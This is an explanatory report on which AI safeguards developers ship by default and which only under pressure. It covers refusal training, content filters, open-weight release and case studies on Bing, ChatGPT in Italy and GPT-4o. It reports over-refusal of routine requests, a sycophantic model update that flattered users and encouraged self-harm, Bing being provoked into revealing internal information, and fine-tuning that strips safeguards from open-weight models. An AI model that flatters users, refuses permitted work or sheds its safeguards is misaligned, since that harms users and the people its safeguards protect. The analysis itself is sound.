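# Which AI safety features developers ship by default and which they ship only under pressure

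## The kinds of safety features and where they sit in an AI product

AI safety features, or safeguards, are measures a developer adds to an AI model, the product around it or its documentation to reduce harm from its use. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to help with a bomb and an invisible mark in a generated picture. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, trained the chatbot to reject inappropriate requests before its first public release (OpenAI, 2022). It added parental controls only in September 2025, almost three years later and after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died filed a wrongful-death lawsuit, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025).

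Where a safeguard sits in the product affects whether developers ship it by default or only under pressure, because its place determines who can switch it off, who pays for it and who benefits. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to write replies. These patterns are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some safeguards are trained into the weights. Others are separate software on the company's servers, and a few are only documents.

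### One request through a hosted chatbot

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a hosted chatbot (one that runs on servers its operator controls) which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and asks for a picture of them for a warning poster at school. The question is sensible, but a poisoner could ask it in almost the same words.

The earliest safeguard is the developer's choice of training data, since a model has trouble explaining material it was never trained on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, gives two examples of data that developers may want to leave out: virology papers, which can make a model more useful for harmful biology, and pictures of nudity, which let an image generator produce sexual fakes of real people. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge than on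 narrow behaviours. It is close to useless for information about the dangers of cleaning products, because the warnings are printed on the bottles.

Refusal training also happens before release. The developer rewards the replies that human raters prefer until the model itself declines certain requests, without a second program. The usual drawback is over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, and the teenager may well run into it. In 2022, OpenAI described a similar trade-off for factual questions, saying that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

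Some safety features are attached to the user's account. When a parent links a teenager's account to their own, ChatGPT automatically reduces graphic content and some kinds of roleplay, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Only the parent can turn this setting off, but it doesn't apply if the teenager uses an adult's account.

The input filter comes next, a separate classifier that checks the request and can block it or send it to a different model. When Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed classifiers in front of the model to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests went to an older, less capable model, and users got a notice. Anthropic had set the classifiers so broadly that they flagged most questions on biology and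 chemistry. They might have flagged the question about cleaning products too.

An output filter does the same job on the reply, before the user sees it. Developers use one because an innocent-looking question can still draw out a dangerous answer, and because people who want such answers learn to disguise their questions. Developers often add both filters to a model with refusal training. Bengio and colleagues call this layering "defence-in-depth". Each layer sometimes fails, so it is better to have several.

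The picture for the poster can carry a mark that shows where it came from, either a watermark (a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise) or provenance metadata (a note attached to the file). Neither prevents anything at the moment of use, but both help people who come across the picture later, provided nobody has removed the mark. The operator may also keep a record of the conversation so that its staff or software can look for misuse that only shows up across many requests.

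The last safeguard in the chain is the model card or system card, a document that sets out a model's intended uses, limits, safety tests and safeguards. The teenager will probably never open it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is an example. Many developers also publish a general policy on severe risks, which is more a promise about future safeguards than a safeguard itself. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all twelve include safeguards at deployment.

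Researchers tend to sort technical safety measures by stage. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) divides them into three layers: training, building the product, and monitoring after release, which includes watermarks. Documentation falls outside this scheme because it influences the people who choose and study models but doesn't affect individual replies.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

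People speak loosely of "ChatGPT" or "Claude" as one thing. For safeguards, it helps to separate four.

The first and most expensive stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to continue text. It will continue a request for poison about as readily as a request for a recipe. Apart from the choice of training data, it has almost no protection. The second stage, post-training, turns it into a model that follows instructions, and developers do refusal training at this stage.

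A finished app combines one or more AI models with other software. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content processing and web access. Filters and account settings are part of the system.

The fourth thing is access through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive the replies. A shop's customer-service assistant may run this way. The model's trained refusals still apply, but ChatGPT's parental controls don't, and the company that builds the assistant has to decide what else to add. OpenAI offers these builders a free filter, which they have to connect themselves. It looks for sexual, hateful or violent text and the promotion of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling*. Even when the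 developer supplies all the parts of a safety feature, it can work differently in the developer's own app and through the API. In most Claude apps, a request that the classifiers flag goes to an older model automatically, whereas API customers must configure that fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

A question such as "does this model have a filter?" may have no single answer. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also planned a variant of that model for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity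 ones still on. A company can vary safeguards this way because classifiers sit outside the model's weights, so it can remove one for a particular customer without changing the model.

### Hosted and open-weight release

All of this assumes that the request passes through a computer that someone other than the user controls. With an open-weight model it need not, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them, run them on their own machine and alter them. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. Some developers offer something in between by letting customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

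When users download a model and run it themselves, they lose much of the protection an operator would provide. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can supply filters alongside the weights, but a user can trivially disable them. Nobody can monitor for misuse centrally or close an abuser's account, and the developer cannot recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its hosted model GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so it restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

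When developers release a model's weights, the only safeguards included are those built in through training. Users can undo refusal training with further training, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Filtering the training data is harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples before training prevented malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers added afterwards. However, a model that knows nothing about biological weapons can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in the relevant textbook, and there is no filter to detect this when the model runs on a private machine.

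Watermarks can also sit either in the software around the model or in its weights. Users can switch off a watermark added by the software that picks each next word, but one trained into the weights is harder to remove. Developers can include a model card with the download, but users can ignore it.

The same model can also be both open-weight and hosted. A company may download an open-weight model and offer it through its own app, with whatever filters the company chooses to add. "Open-weight" therefore describes what the original developer can guarantee, while the safety features a user gets depend on who runs the model.

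### Who pays and who benefits

A safeguard places a burden on somebody, often through lost usefulness as much as expense, and the people who bear it are frequently not the ones it protects. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a market failure. If an AI system helps someone make a sexual image of a real person without consent, the victim is neither the buyer nor the seller. The company's accounts include the expense of prevention but little of the harm. The table shows who bears the burden of each kind of safeguard and whom it protects.

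| Safeguard | Where it sits | After download | Who bears the cost | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Weights | Stays, and is hard to undo | Developer; researchers who need the missing knowledge | Third parties and the public |
| Refusal training | Weights | Stays until someone trains it away | Developer; users with harmless requests | Possible victims; vulnerable users |
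| Input and output filters | Software around the model | Optional | Developer or app builder; users with harmless requests | Third parties and the public; the app builder's reputation |
| Monitoring of use | Operator's records | Gone | Developer; users and businesses that give up privacy | The public |
| Watermarks and provenance metadata | The output | Depends on the method | Developer; users who would rather hide the origin | People who see the output later; people in faked images |
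| Account controls | The user's account | Gone | Developer; parents' time and teenagers' freedom | Minors and their families |
| Model or system card | A separate document | Available to read | Developer, in work and in disclosure | Business customers, researchers, regulators |

The drawbacks of safety features vary a good deal. Casper and colleagues mention one method of filtering training data that used less than 1% as much computing power as the training run. Its main drawback was that it threw out a large number of harmless documents. Content filters use extra computing power on the requests they check, and they annoy people. Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate would have varied by user, with a biologist running into them constantly and a novelist perhaps never. Anthropic also required businesses to let it keep all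 their traffic with the model for 30 days for safety purposes, a real concession for a firm with confidential data.

Some safeguards protect the customers who pay for an AI product, so there is demand for them. OpenAI, for example, offered its free moderation filter to developers as protection for their own applications, and a shop has obvious reasons not to want its assistant producing hate speech. Other safeguards have no such demand, and competition further discourages them, because a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose buyers to one that does not. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that technical protections for open-weight models may stay underused unless developers get stronger incentives or clearer norms.

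Developers have some reason to protect strangers, despite the pattern in the table, because they also worry about their reputations and lawsuits. Fable 5 doesn't fit that pattern well. It launched with classifiers that inconvenienced paying customers to protect other people from cyberattacks or worse. The classifiers also allowed Anthropic to sell the model widely, since it had held back general release of models this capable until it had safeguards it considered strong enough. A watermark opens no comparable market, at least among ordinary users, because the person who pays for a picture gets little from the mark and most of the people who need it aren't customers.

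## What "by default" and "under pressure" mean

A safeguard is a default if it is active for users who haven't changed any settings. The same safeguard can be a default in one product or country but not in another, so it helps to treat default status as a matter of degree.

The strongest defaults are on for everyone and no user can remove them, like refusals trained into a hosted model. Others are on until somebody switches them off, like the limits on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account, which a parent can lift. Some are defaults only in the consumer app, like the automatic switch to an older model in most Claude apps. Others are defaults only in some countries. In 2023, OpenAI brought in an outside company, Yoti, to check the ages of ChatGPT users only in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Garante Privacy, the Italian data protection authority.

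At the weak end, a safeguard is available only on request, so users have to know about it and ask. OpenAI told Garante Privacy that, from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, users could keep their conversations out of model training by contacting customer support. It added a web form in February 2023 and a switch in the settings that April. Each step made the choice easier, but the protection stayed off for anyone who did nothing. In *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced a business subscription that would instead keep conversations out of training by default.

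### Four kinds of adoption

"Under pressure" covers several situations. The four labels this report uses for how a safeguard comes to market are its own, not standard terms in the field.

- Unprompted adoption: the developer ships a safeguard when no incident, lawsuit, investigation, pledge or rule has called for it.
- Anticipatory adoption: the developer ships it after a public pledge, or while a rule is proposed or passed but not yet binding.
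- Reactive adoption: the developer ships it after a specific incident, press report, lawsuit or investigation.
- Compelled adoption: the developer ships it because a binding law or order requires it.

A feature counts as shipped under pressure unless the developer adopted it unprompted. A developer's own public pledge counts as pressure, since breaking it can be embarrassing. These labels are weak evidence of motive. A company may add a safeguard unprompted because it expects to sell more subscriptions, and the staff who build one under pressure may have been asking for it for years.

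### Five tests

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If a safeguard was on the market before an incident, the incident didn't cause it. But a safeguard released after an incident wasn't necessarily a response to it, because it may have been in development for months. Developers also change their products so often that almost any change follows some incident. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

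The time between public pressure and a new safeguard is useful evidence only if we also consider how long the safeguard takes to build. A company can change a usage limit in an afternoon, so a new limit two days after a scandal is probably a response to it. A complicated age-verification system released just as quickly was more likely already in development. Long gaps are harder to interpret because the engineering may have been slow or the two events may be unrelated.

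Rivals' behavior offers some outside evidence of whether a developer added a safeguard because of pressure. If competitors who faced no such pressure add the same safeguard at about the same time, they may all be responding to a new technique or to what customers want. But a scandal at one company can also frighten others into acting.

If a safeguard applies only in countries whose governments demanded it, as with the Grok chatbot's country-by-country blocking of some sexualised images, the demand is the obvious explanation. A worldwide release is weaker evidence of goodwill, because the developer may find it simpler to run one version of a product than two.

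Finally, a developer may loosen a safeguard because it never wanted one and the pressure has eased, or because its engineers have fixed the underlying fault. A safeguard may also stay for years only because removing it would draw press coverage.

### Bing Chat's conversation limits, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of its new AI-powered Bing search engine, which included a chatbot, on 7 February 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). At first, Microsoft did not limit the length of conversations, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

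A week later, Microsoft reviewed the preview in *The new Bing & Edge*, which Fortune (2023) quoted and dated to Wednesday 15 February. Microsoft was mostly pleased, reporting that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft thought most people wouldn't run into this. Microsoft was considering a tool for clearing the conversation and starting again, but didn't mention a cap.

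Two days later, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In a second post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, it explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) added as background that journalists and researchers had been getting the chatbot to become "emotional" and to reveal internal information.

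The cap was probably reactive. Microsoft already knew about the technical problem on Wednesday and had a mild remedy in mind, so the problem alone doesn't explain the hard limit on Friday. Microsoft had also reported trouble after 15 questions, yet it set the limit at five. It seems to have wanted the strange conversations to stop at once, though it may have just been cautious.

Google complicates this a little, because its chatbot Bard already had a cap when it opened to the public on 21 March. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) described the cap as a guardrail to keep conversations helpful and on topic. Since the cap was there from the start, it may simply have been sensible engineering for the chatbots of the time, but Google had also had a month to watch what happened to Microsoft. The border test doesn't help, because no government had demanded the cap.

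Microsoft soon began to loosen the limits. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that within days, after a backlash on social media, the company allowed six turns per session and 60 per day and promised to bring back longer chats. On 8 March it raised the limits to 10 and 120. Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi credited steady engineering progress, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, six times the original figures.

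Microsoft's decision to raise Bing Chat's turn cap is partly a case of a safeguard lapsing when the pressure eased. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes a real repair, a tagging system that helped the model keep track of who had said what. But the first increase probably came too soon for repairs to explain much of it, and by then the loudest pressure was coming from users who wanted the cap removed.

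### ChatGPT's return to Italy, March to April 2023

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later, the Italian regulator Garante Privacy ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, the regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and no age check on a service meant for people aged 13 and over. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would stop offering ChatGPT in Italy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

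On 11 April, the regulator set its terms for lifting the suspension. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. These seven included a clearer privacy notice, tools for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age gate (a step that asks for users' age before letting them in). OpenAI also had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September.

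ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). But OpenAI's changes that month did not all have the same cause.

The age gate is the clearest case of compelled adoption. OpenAI had no age check before the suspension and added one within 17 days of the order. New users had to enter a date of birth. OpenAI turned away anyone who gave an age under 13 and required users aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed. The later Yoti checks, which let users prove their age with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card, applied only in Italy.

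OpenAI disputed this reading. It told Garante Privacy that neither Italian nor EU law required age verification, and that it had complied "voluntarily" to go beyond normal market practice. The regulator answered that OpenAI had not committed to considering age verification until after the order. Even if OpenAI was right about the law, "voluntarily" overstates how free the choice was, because OpenAI was meeting a condition for reopening in Italy.

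The courts haven't settled that legal question. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly over the missing age checks. Tribunale di Roma (2026) sided with OpenAI on 18 March 2026, ruling that the case should have passed to the Irish regulator once Ireland became OpenAI's recognised base in the EU in February 2024. That ruling was about who may punish OpenAI, so it doesn't change the fact that OpenAI added the age gate under an order.

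The form for objecting to the use of personal data was available more widely than the age gate. OpenAI offered it across the EU, although the regulator had asked for it "at least" for people connecting from Italy. The same data protection law applies throughout the EU, and France and Spain had opened their own inquiries, so the wider release was not necessarily voluntary. The form was not easy to use because, according to ThePrint, people had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT was processing their data.

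The new chat-history setting is the hardest to classify. On 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI let all users turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Dastin and Tong (2023, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*) that the feature came from a months-long effort and not from Italy's ban.

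Murati had an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. OpenAI had already moved from email requests to a web form in February, before the Italian regulator stepped in, and it released the switch worldwide. Still, the regulator had asked for an easily accessible way for users to object, due within the week. OpenAI was most likely already building the switch, and Italy's deadline may have affected the release date.

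### The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

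Before launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI later suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

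The withdrawal was reactive, because it followed a specific incident, but it is less clear how much outside pressure mattered. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Willison (2025) mentions hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI had also been monitoring user feedback and internal signals over the weekend. Either outside pressure or this monitoring could explain the speed of the withdrawal, since the old version was ready to go back into service.

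The testers' doubts are better evidence because they show that OpenAI had a hint of the problem before launch and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days, after the public had used it. Public use gave the company much stronger evidence of the problem than a few testers' impressions had, and a reason to worry about its reputation. No regulator had to step in, perhaps because the people complaining were also customers.

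We learn little here from the border test or a comparison with rivals, because no country had demanded the withdrawal and other companies had no such update to withdraw. To judge whether the safeguard lapses, we have to look at the new launch checks. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems of personality or behaviour block a launch. Outsiders would struggle to notice if it later relaxed those checks, unless it published the results.

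### Why well-known incidents are a poor sample

All three cases are easy to reconstruct because they made the news, which also makes them a poor guide to how often developers act under pressure. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the record of the Italian case consists of the Reuters story on ChatGPT's new privacy controls. Faults that developers find and fix before launch usually don't make the news. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and held back the GPT-4o update in April 2025, there would have been no incident to study, and the decision might never have become public.

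Starting from famous incidents and looking for the safeguards that followed will turn up many reactive ones. Starting from company announcements creates the opposite problem, because developers choose how to explain their decisions. Microsoft, for example, presented the Bing cap as a response to user feedback and did not mention the journalists. Starting with a list of safeguards and checking what preceded each one is fairer, although it still misses safeguards that developers never announced.

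## Refusal training and content filters

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 with both trained refusals and a content filter, and nobody had ordered OpenAI to add either. Both are therefore good candidates for safeguards that developers ship by default. Since then, some companies have relaxed theirs, and China has begun to regulate refusals by law.

### How a model learns to refuse

The classic method for refusal training comes from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

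People first write example answers. For most requests the example is a helpful reply, but for a request such as help stealing a bank password, it can be a polite refusal. The developer then trains the model to imitate these examples. This teaches it to refuse obvious cases, but people can write only a limited number of examples.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same request and people rank them, which is quicker than writing new ones. The developer uses the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given request. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between them predicts which answer people prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If a refusal scores 2 and a set of working instructions scores 0, there is an 88% chance that a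 rater prefers the refusal, compared with 50% if the scores are equal.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers many new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training makes the model worse at other things. The InstructGPT team greatly reduced this problem by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text.

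AI models can also do the rating. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a short list of written principles. This is cheaper than using human raters and spares people from reading unpleasant material.

With either kind of rater, the model mostly learns from examples of good and bad answers, so it may learn the wrong rule for what makes an answer bad. If most of the training requests that contain the word "kill" deserve a refusal, the model may also refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen computer process.

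A newer method, deliberative alignment, teaches the model the rules themselves. It suits reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *STAR-1* (2025) applies the method on a small scale, with about a thousand training examples. It sorts harmful requests into eight categories. A request for help with a deceptive email to steal banking details, for example, falls under privacy and personal data. Each category has a policy with an objective and rules for responding, which draws on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

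In this kind of training, a capable "teacher" model is given a request and the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains the final model on these examples so that it learns to identify the right policy and apply it without a reminder. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers. It also traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the base model.

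OpenAI's Model Spec is a written policy for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules, such as not helping to make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults that users or app builders can override. For instance, a user can usually get the model to insult them by asking. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the document fully. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then go wrong in a new situation, and OpenAI thinks deliberative alignment helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

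### How a filter decides

A content filter scores each message for every kind of harm it covers, and software blocks the message if any score exceeds a chosen threshold.

The scores mean different things in different products. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means more confidence that the text breaks OpenAI's policy, but it isn't a probability, according to a Microsoft forum answer, *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*. Microsoft's own filter sorts text by severity. The filter in Google's Gemini API rates text by how likely it is to be unsafe, so "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second is arguably worse, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Google's cloud service for businesses uses both likelihood and severity unless the customer chooses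 otherwise, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, whatever the score measures. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. The figures in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical of filters that look for something rare.

| Block messages that score at least | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Harmless share of all blocked messages |
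|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 4,995 | 98% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless messages, but harmless messages are so common that they make up 92% of everything it blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 30 more harmful messages, but wrongly blocks about 30 more harmless messages for each harmful one stopped. Lowering it further to 0.3 stops only eight more harmful messages and wrongly blocks about 500 more harmless messages for each.

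Whether it is worth blocking innocent messages to stop a harmful one depends on the harm. Blocking 500 innocent messages to stop one crude joke would be absurd, but it may be sensible if the one message would have helped somebody make a weapon. A developer may therefore run a very strict filter for weapons and a relaxed one for swearing.

Customers notice when filters block harmless messages. Müller (2025), a Microsoft customer whose software transcribes psychiatry sessions for licensed clinicians, complained on the company's support forum that its filter was blocking material the clinicians had to document. Psychiatric patients talk about suicide and violence, so a filter that looks for those subjects will flag many of their sessions.

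Refusal training causes similar trouble, and it can be hard to tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, reported refusals of requests as routine as booking a medical appointment, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their weakest setting. The reply was a polite apology of the kind models write, so the refusal probably came from the model rather than a filter. These two unverified forum complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that over-refusal can make a product useless to a paying customer.

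OpenAI's Model Spec now has rules against lecturing users, a milder form of over-refusal. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts a lecture on the ethics of tobacco as a violation.

### What the major providers switch on

All the major providers train their models to refuse some requests. Their use of content filters varies much more, at least where companies build their own apps through an API.

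OpenAI still leaves general content filtering to app developers. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, describe moderation tools that it gives developers to support their own users.

Microsoft sells many of the same OpenAI models through its Azure cloud service, where the filter is on from the start. It covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and grades the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. By default it blocks anything medium or high in the user's message or the model's reply, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft applies its default protections to every model in the service except audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. Customers can weaken the filter somewhat themselves, but Müller had to ask for a special exemption and was still waiting.

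Whether an app built on an OpenAI model has a filter by default therefore depends on which company sold the access. Microsoft sells to many large organisations, which may care more about avoiding embarrassment than about the occasional blocked message. That could explain the difference, though Microsoft doesn't give it as the reason.

Google used to turn on its adjustable content filters by default, but for its newer models it now leaves that to app builders. In mid-2024, it blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in every category unless the app builder changed the setting. By November 2025, the default for its newer stable models was to block nothing in most categories. The adjustable filters are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. They cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the safeguards.

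Google still has protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that no customer can disable, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*, the guide for its app-building platform, Firebase. Google says it turned the other filters off by default because of its models' "inherent safety", which amounts to saying that refusal training now does what those filters did. That may well be true, since models have improved a great deal since 2024. But an app builder who relied on the old default and moved to a newer model would have lost a layer of protection without changing any settings.

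Anthropic relies mainly on trained refusals, classifiers it runs itself for the most dangerous subjects, and rules for its customers. It revises the rules every year. The latest version, described in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), took effect on 12 November. Anthropic had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Several sections of its policy already banned this, so it combined those bans into one section. The rules can't block messages, but they give Anthropic clear grounds for closing accounts.

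### Why refusals came early

Developers may have adopted these safeguards early for commercial reasons. A chatbot that abuses people or invents facts is hard to sell, as two companies had learned publicly before ChatGPT appeared.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day and apologised. Microsoft had built some filtering into Tay, but not enough to stop people who were trying to break it. In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing. Scientists soon showed that it could produce confident, well-formatted nonsense, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later and was very successful.

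The contrast is suggestive, but refusals were only one of many differences between ChatGPT and Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT made things up, but it was a general assistant rather than a tool for scientists. OpenAI published the InstructGPT method in March 2022, eight months before Galactica, so it can't have developed refusal training in response to Meta's trouble. Tay is a more plausible influence because its story was well known in the industry.

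InstructGPT is better evidence for the commercial explanation. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, an older model that was more than a hundred times larger but hadn't had this training. That was a large gain for a company that wanted to sell access to its models. Once OpenAI had the raters and the reward model, it needed little else to teach the model to refuse.

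But in the same experiment, the raters had put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, and the model's answers were only slightly less toxic than GPT-3's and no less biased. So the ratings mainly show that people wanted a model that followed instructions, not that they wanted one that refused.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm among OpenAI's aims, along with keeping its "license to operate", which means avoiding a scandal that would turn the public or governments against it. OpenAI added refusals to ChatGPT on its own initiative, but fear of future pressure was probably part of the reason.

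If companies keep refusals partly for commercial reasons, they are probably willing to drop those that annoy customers and do little for their reputation. Google's change to its filters fits this prediction fairly well, since there is no sign that anyone other than, perhaps, customers pressed the company to make it.

### OpenAI and adult content

Sexual content is a harder case because many users want it and it can easily cause a scandal. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included a rule against responding with content that is "not safe for work".

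OpenAI loosened its content rules in February 2025. Under the new tiers, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI still completely prohibited sexual content involving minors, restricted dangerous information and sensitive personal data, and allowed the model to write erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. OpenAI presented the wider update as a commitment to intellectual freedom, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

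The product changed more slowly than the document. *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* (Wilkins) describes users still asking for looser restrictions eight months later. Sam Altman then announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults from December. He responded to criticism of the decision by saying that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

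OpenAI missed its December deadline for ChatGPT's "adult mode", and then missed the next one. The company said it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons:

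- Engineers had trouble getting models that had learned to avoid sexual content to produce it reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also wrote illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, so it could have let in a large number of children.
- Advisers worried that users would become emotionally attached to the chatbot, and some staff didn't think the project suited OpenAI's mission.
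- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

OpenAI said only that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects before deciding whether to allow adult content in ChatGPT. In September 2026 there was no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

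The commercial explanation still fits this case, though less neatly. OpenAI relaxed its written rule when users were complaining, then kept the restriction in the product when investors decided the extra business wasn't worth the trouble. The lawsuits concerned suicide, not erotica, but they seem to have made OpenAI more cautious about anything that could deepen people's attachment to a chatbot.

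A developer can adopt a safeguard unprompted and later keep it under pressure. OpenAI chose to restrict sexual content in 2024 without an obvious push from outside. By 2026 it wanted to lift the restriction for adults, but outside pressure helped stop it. OpenAI also struggled to undo part of its refusal training safely because the training had worked so well.

### Refusals required by law in China

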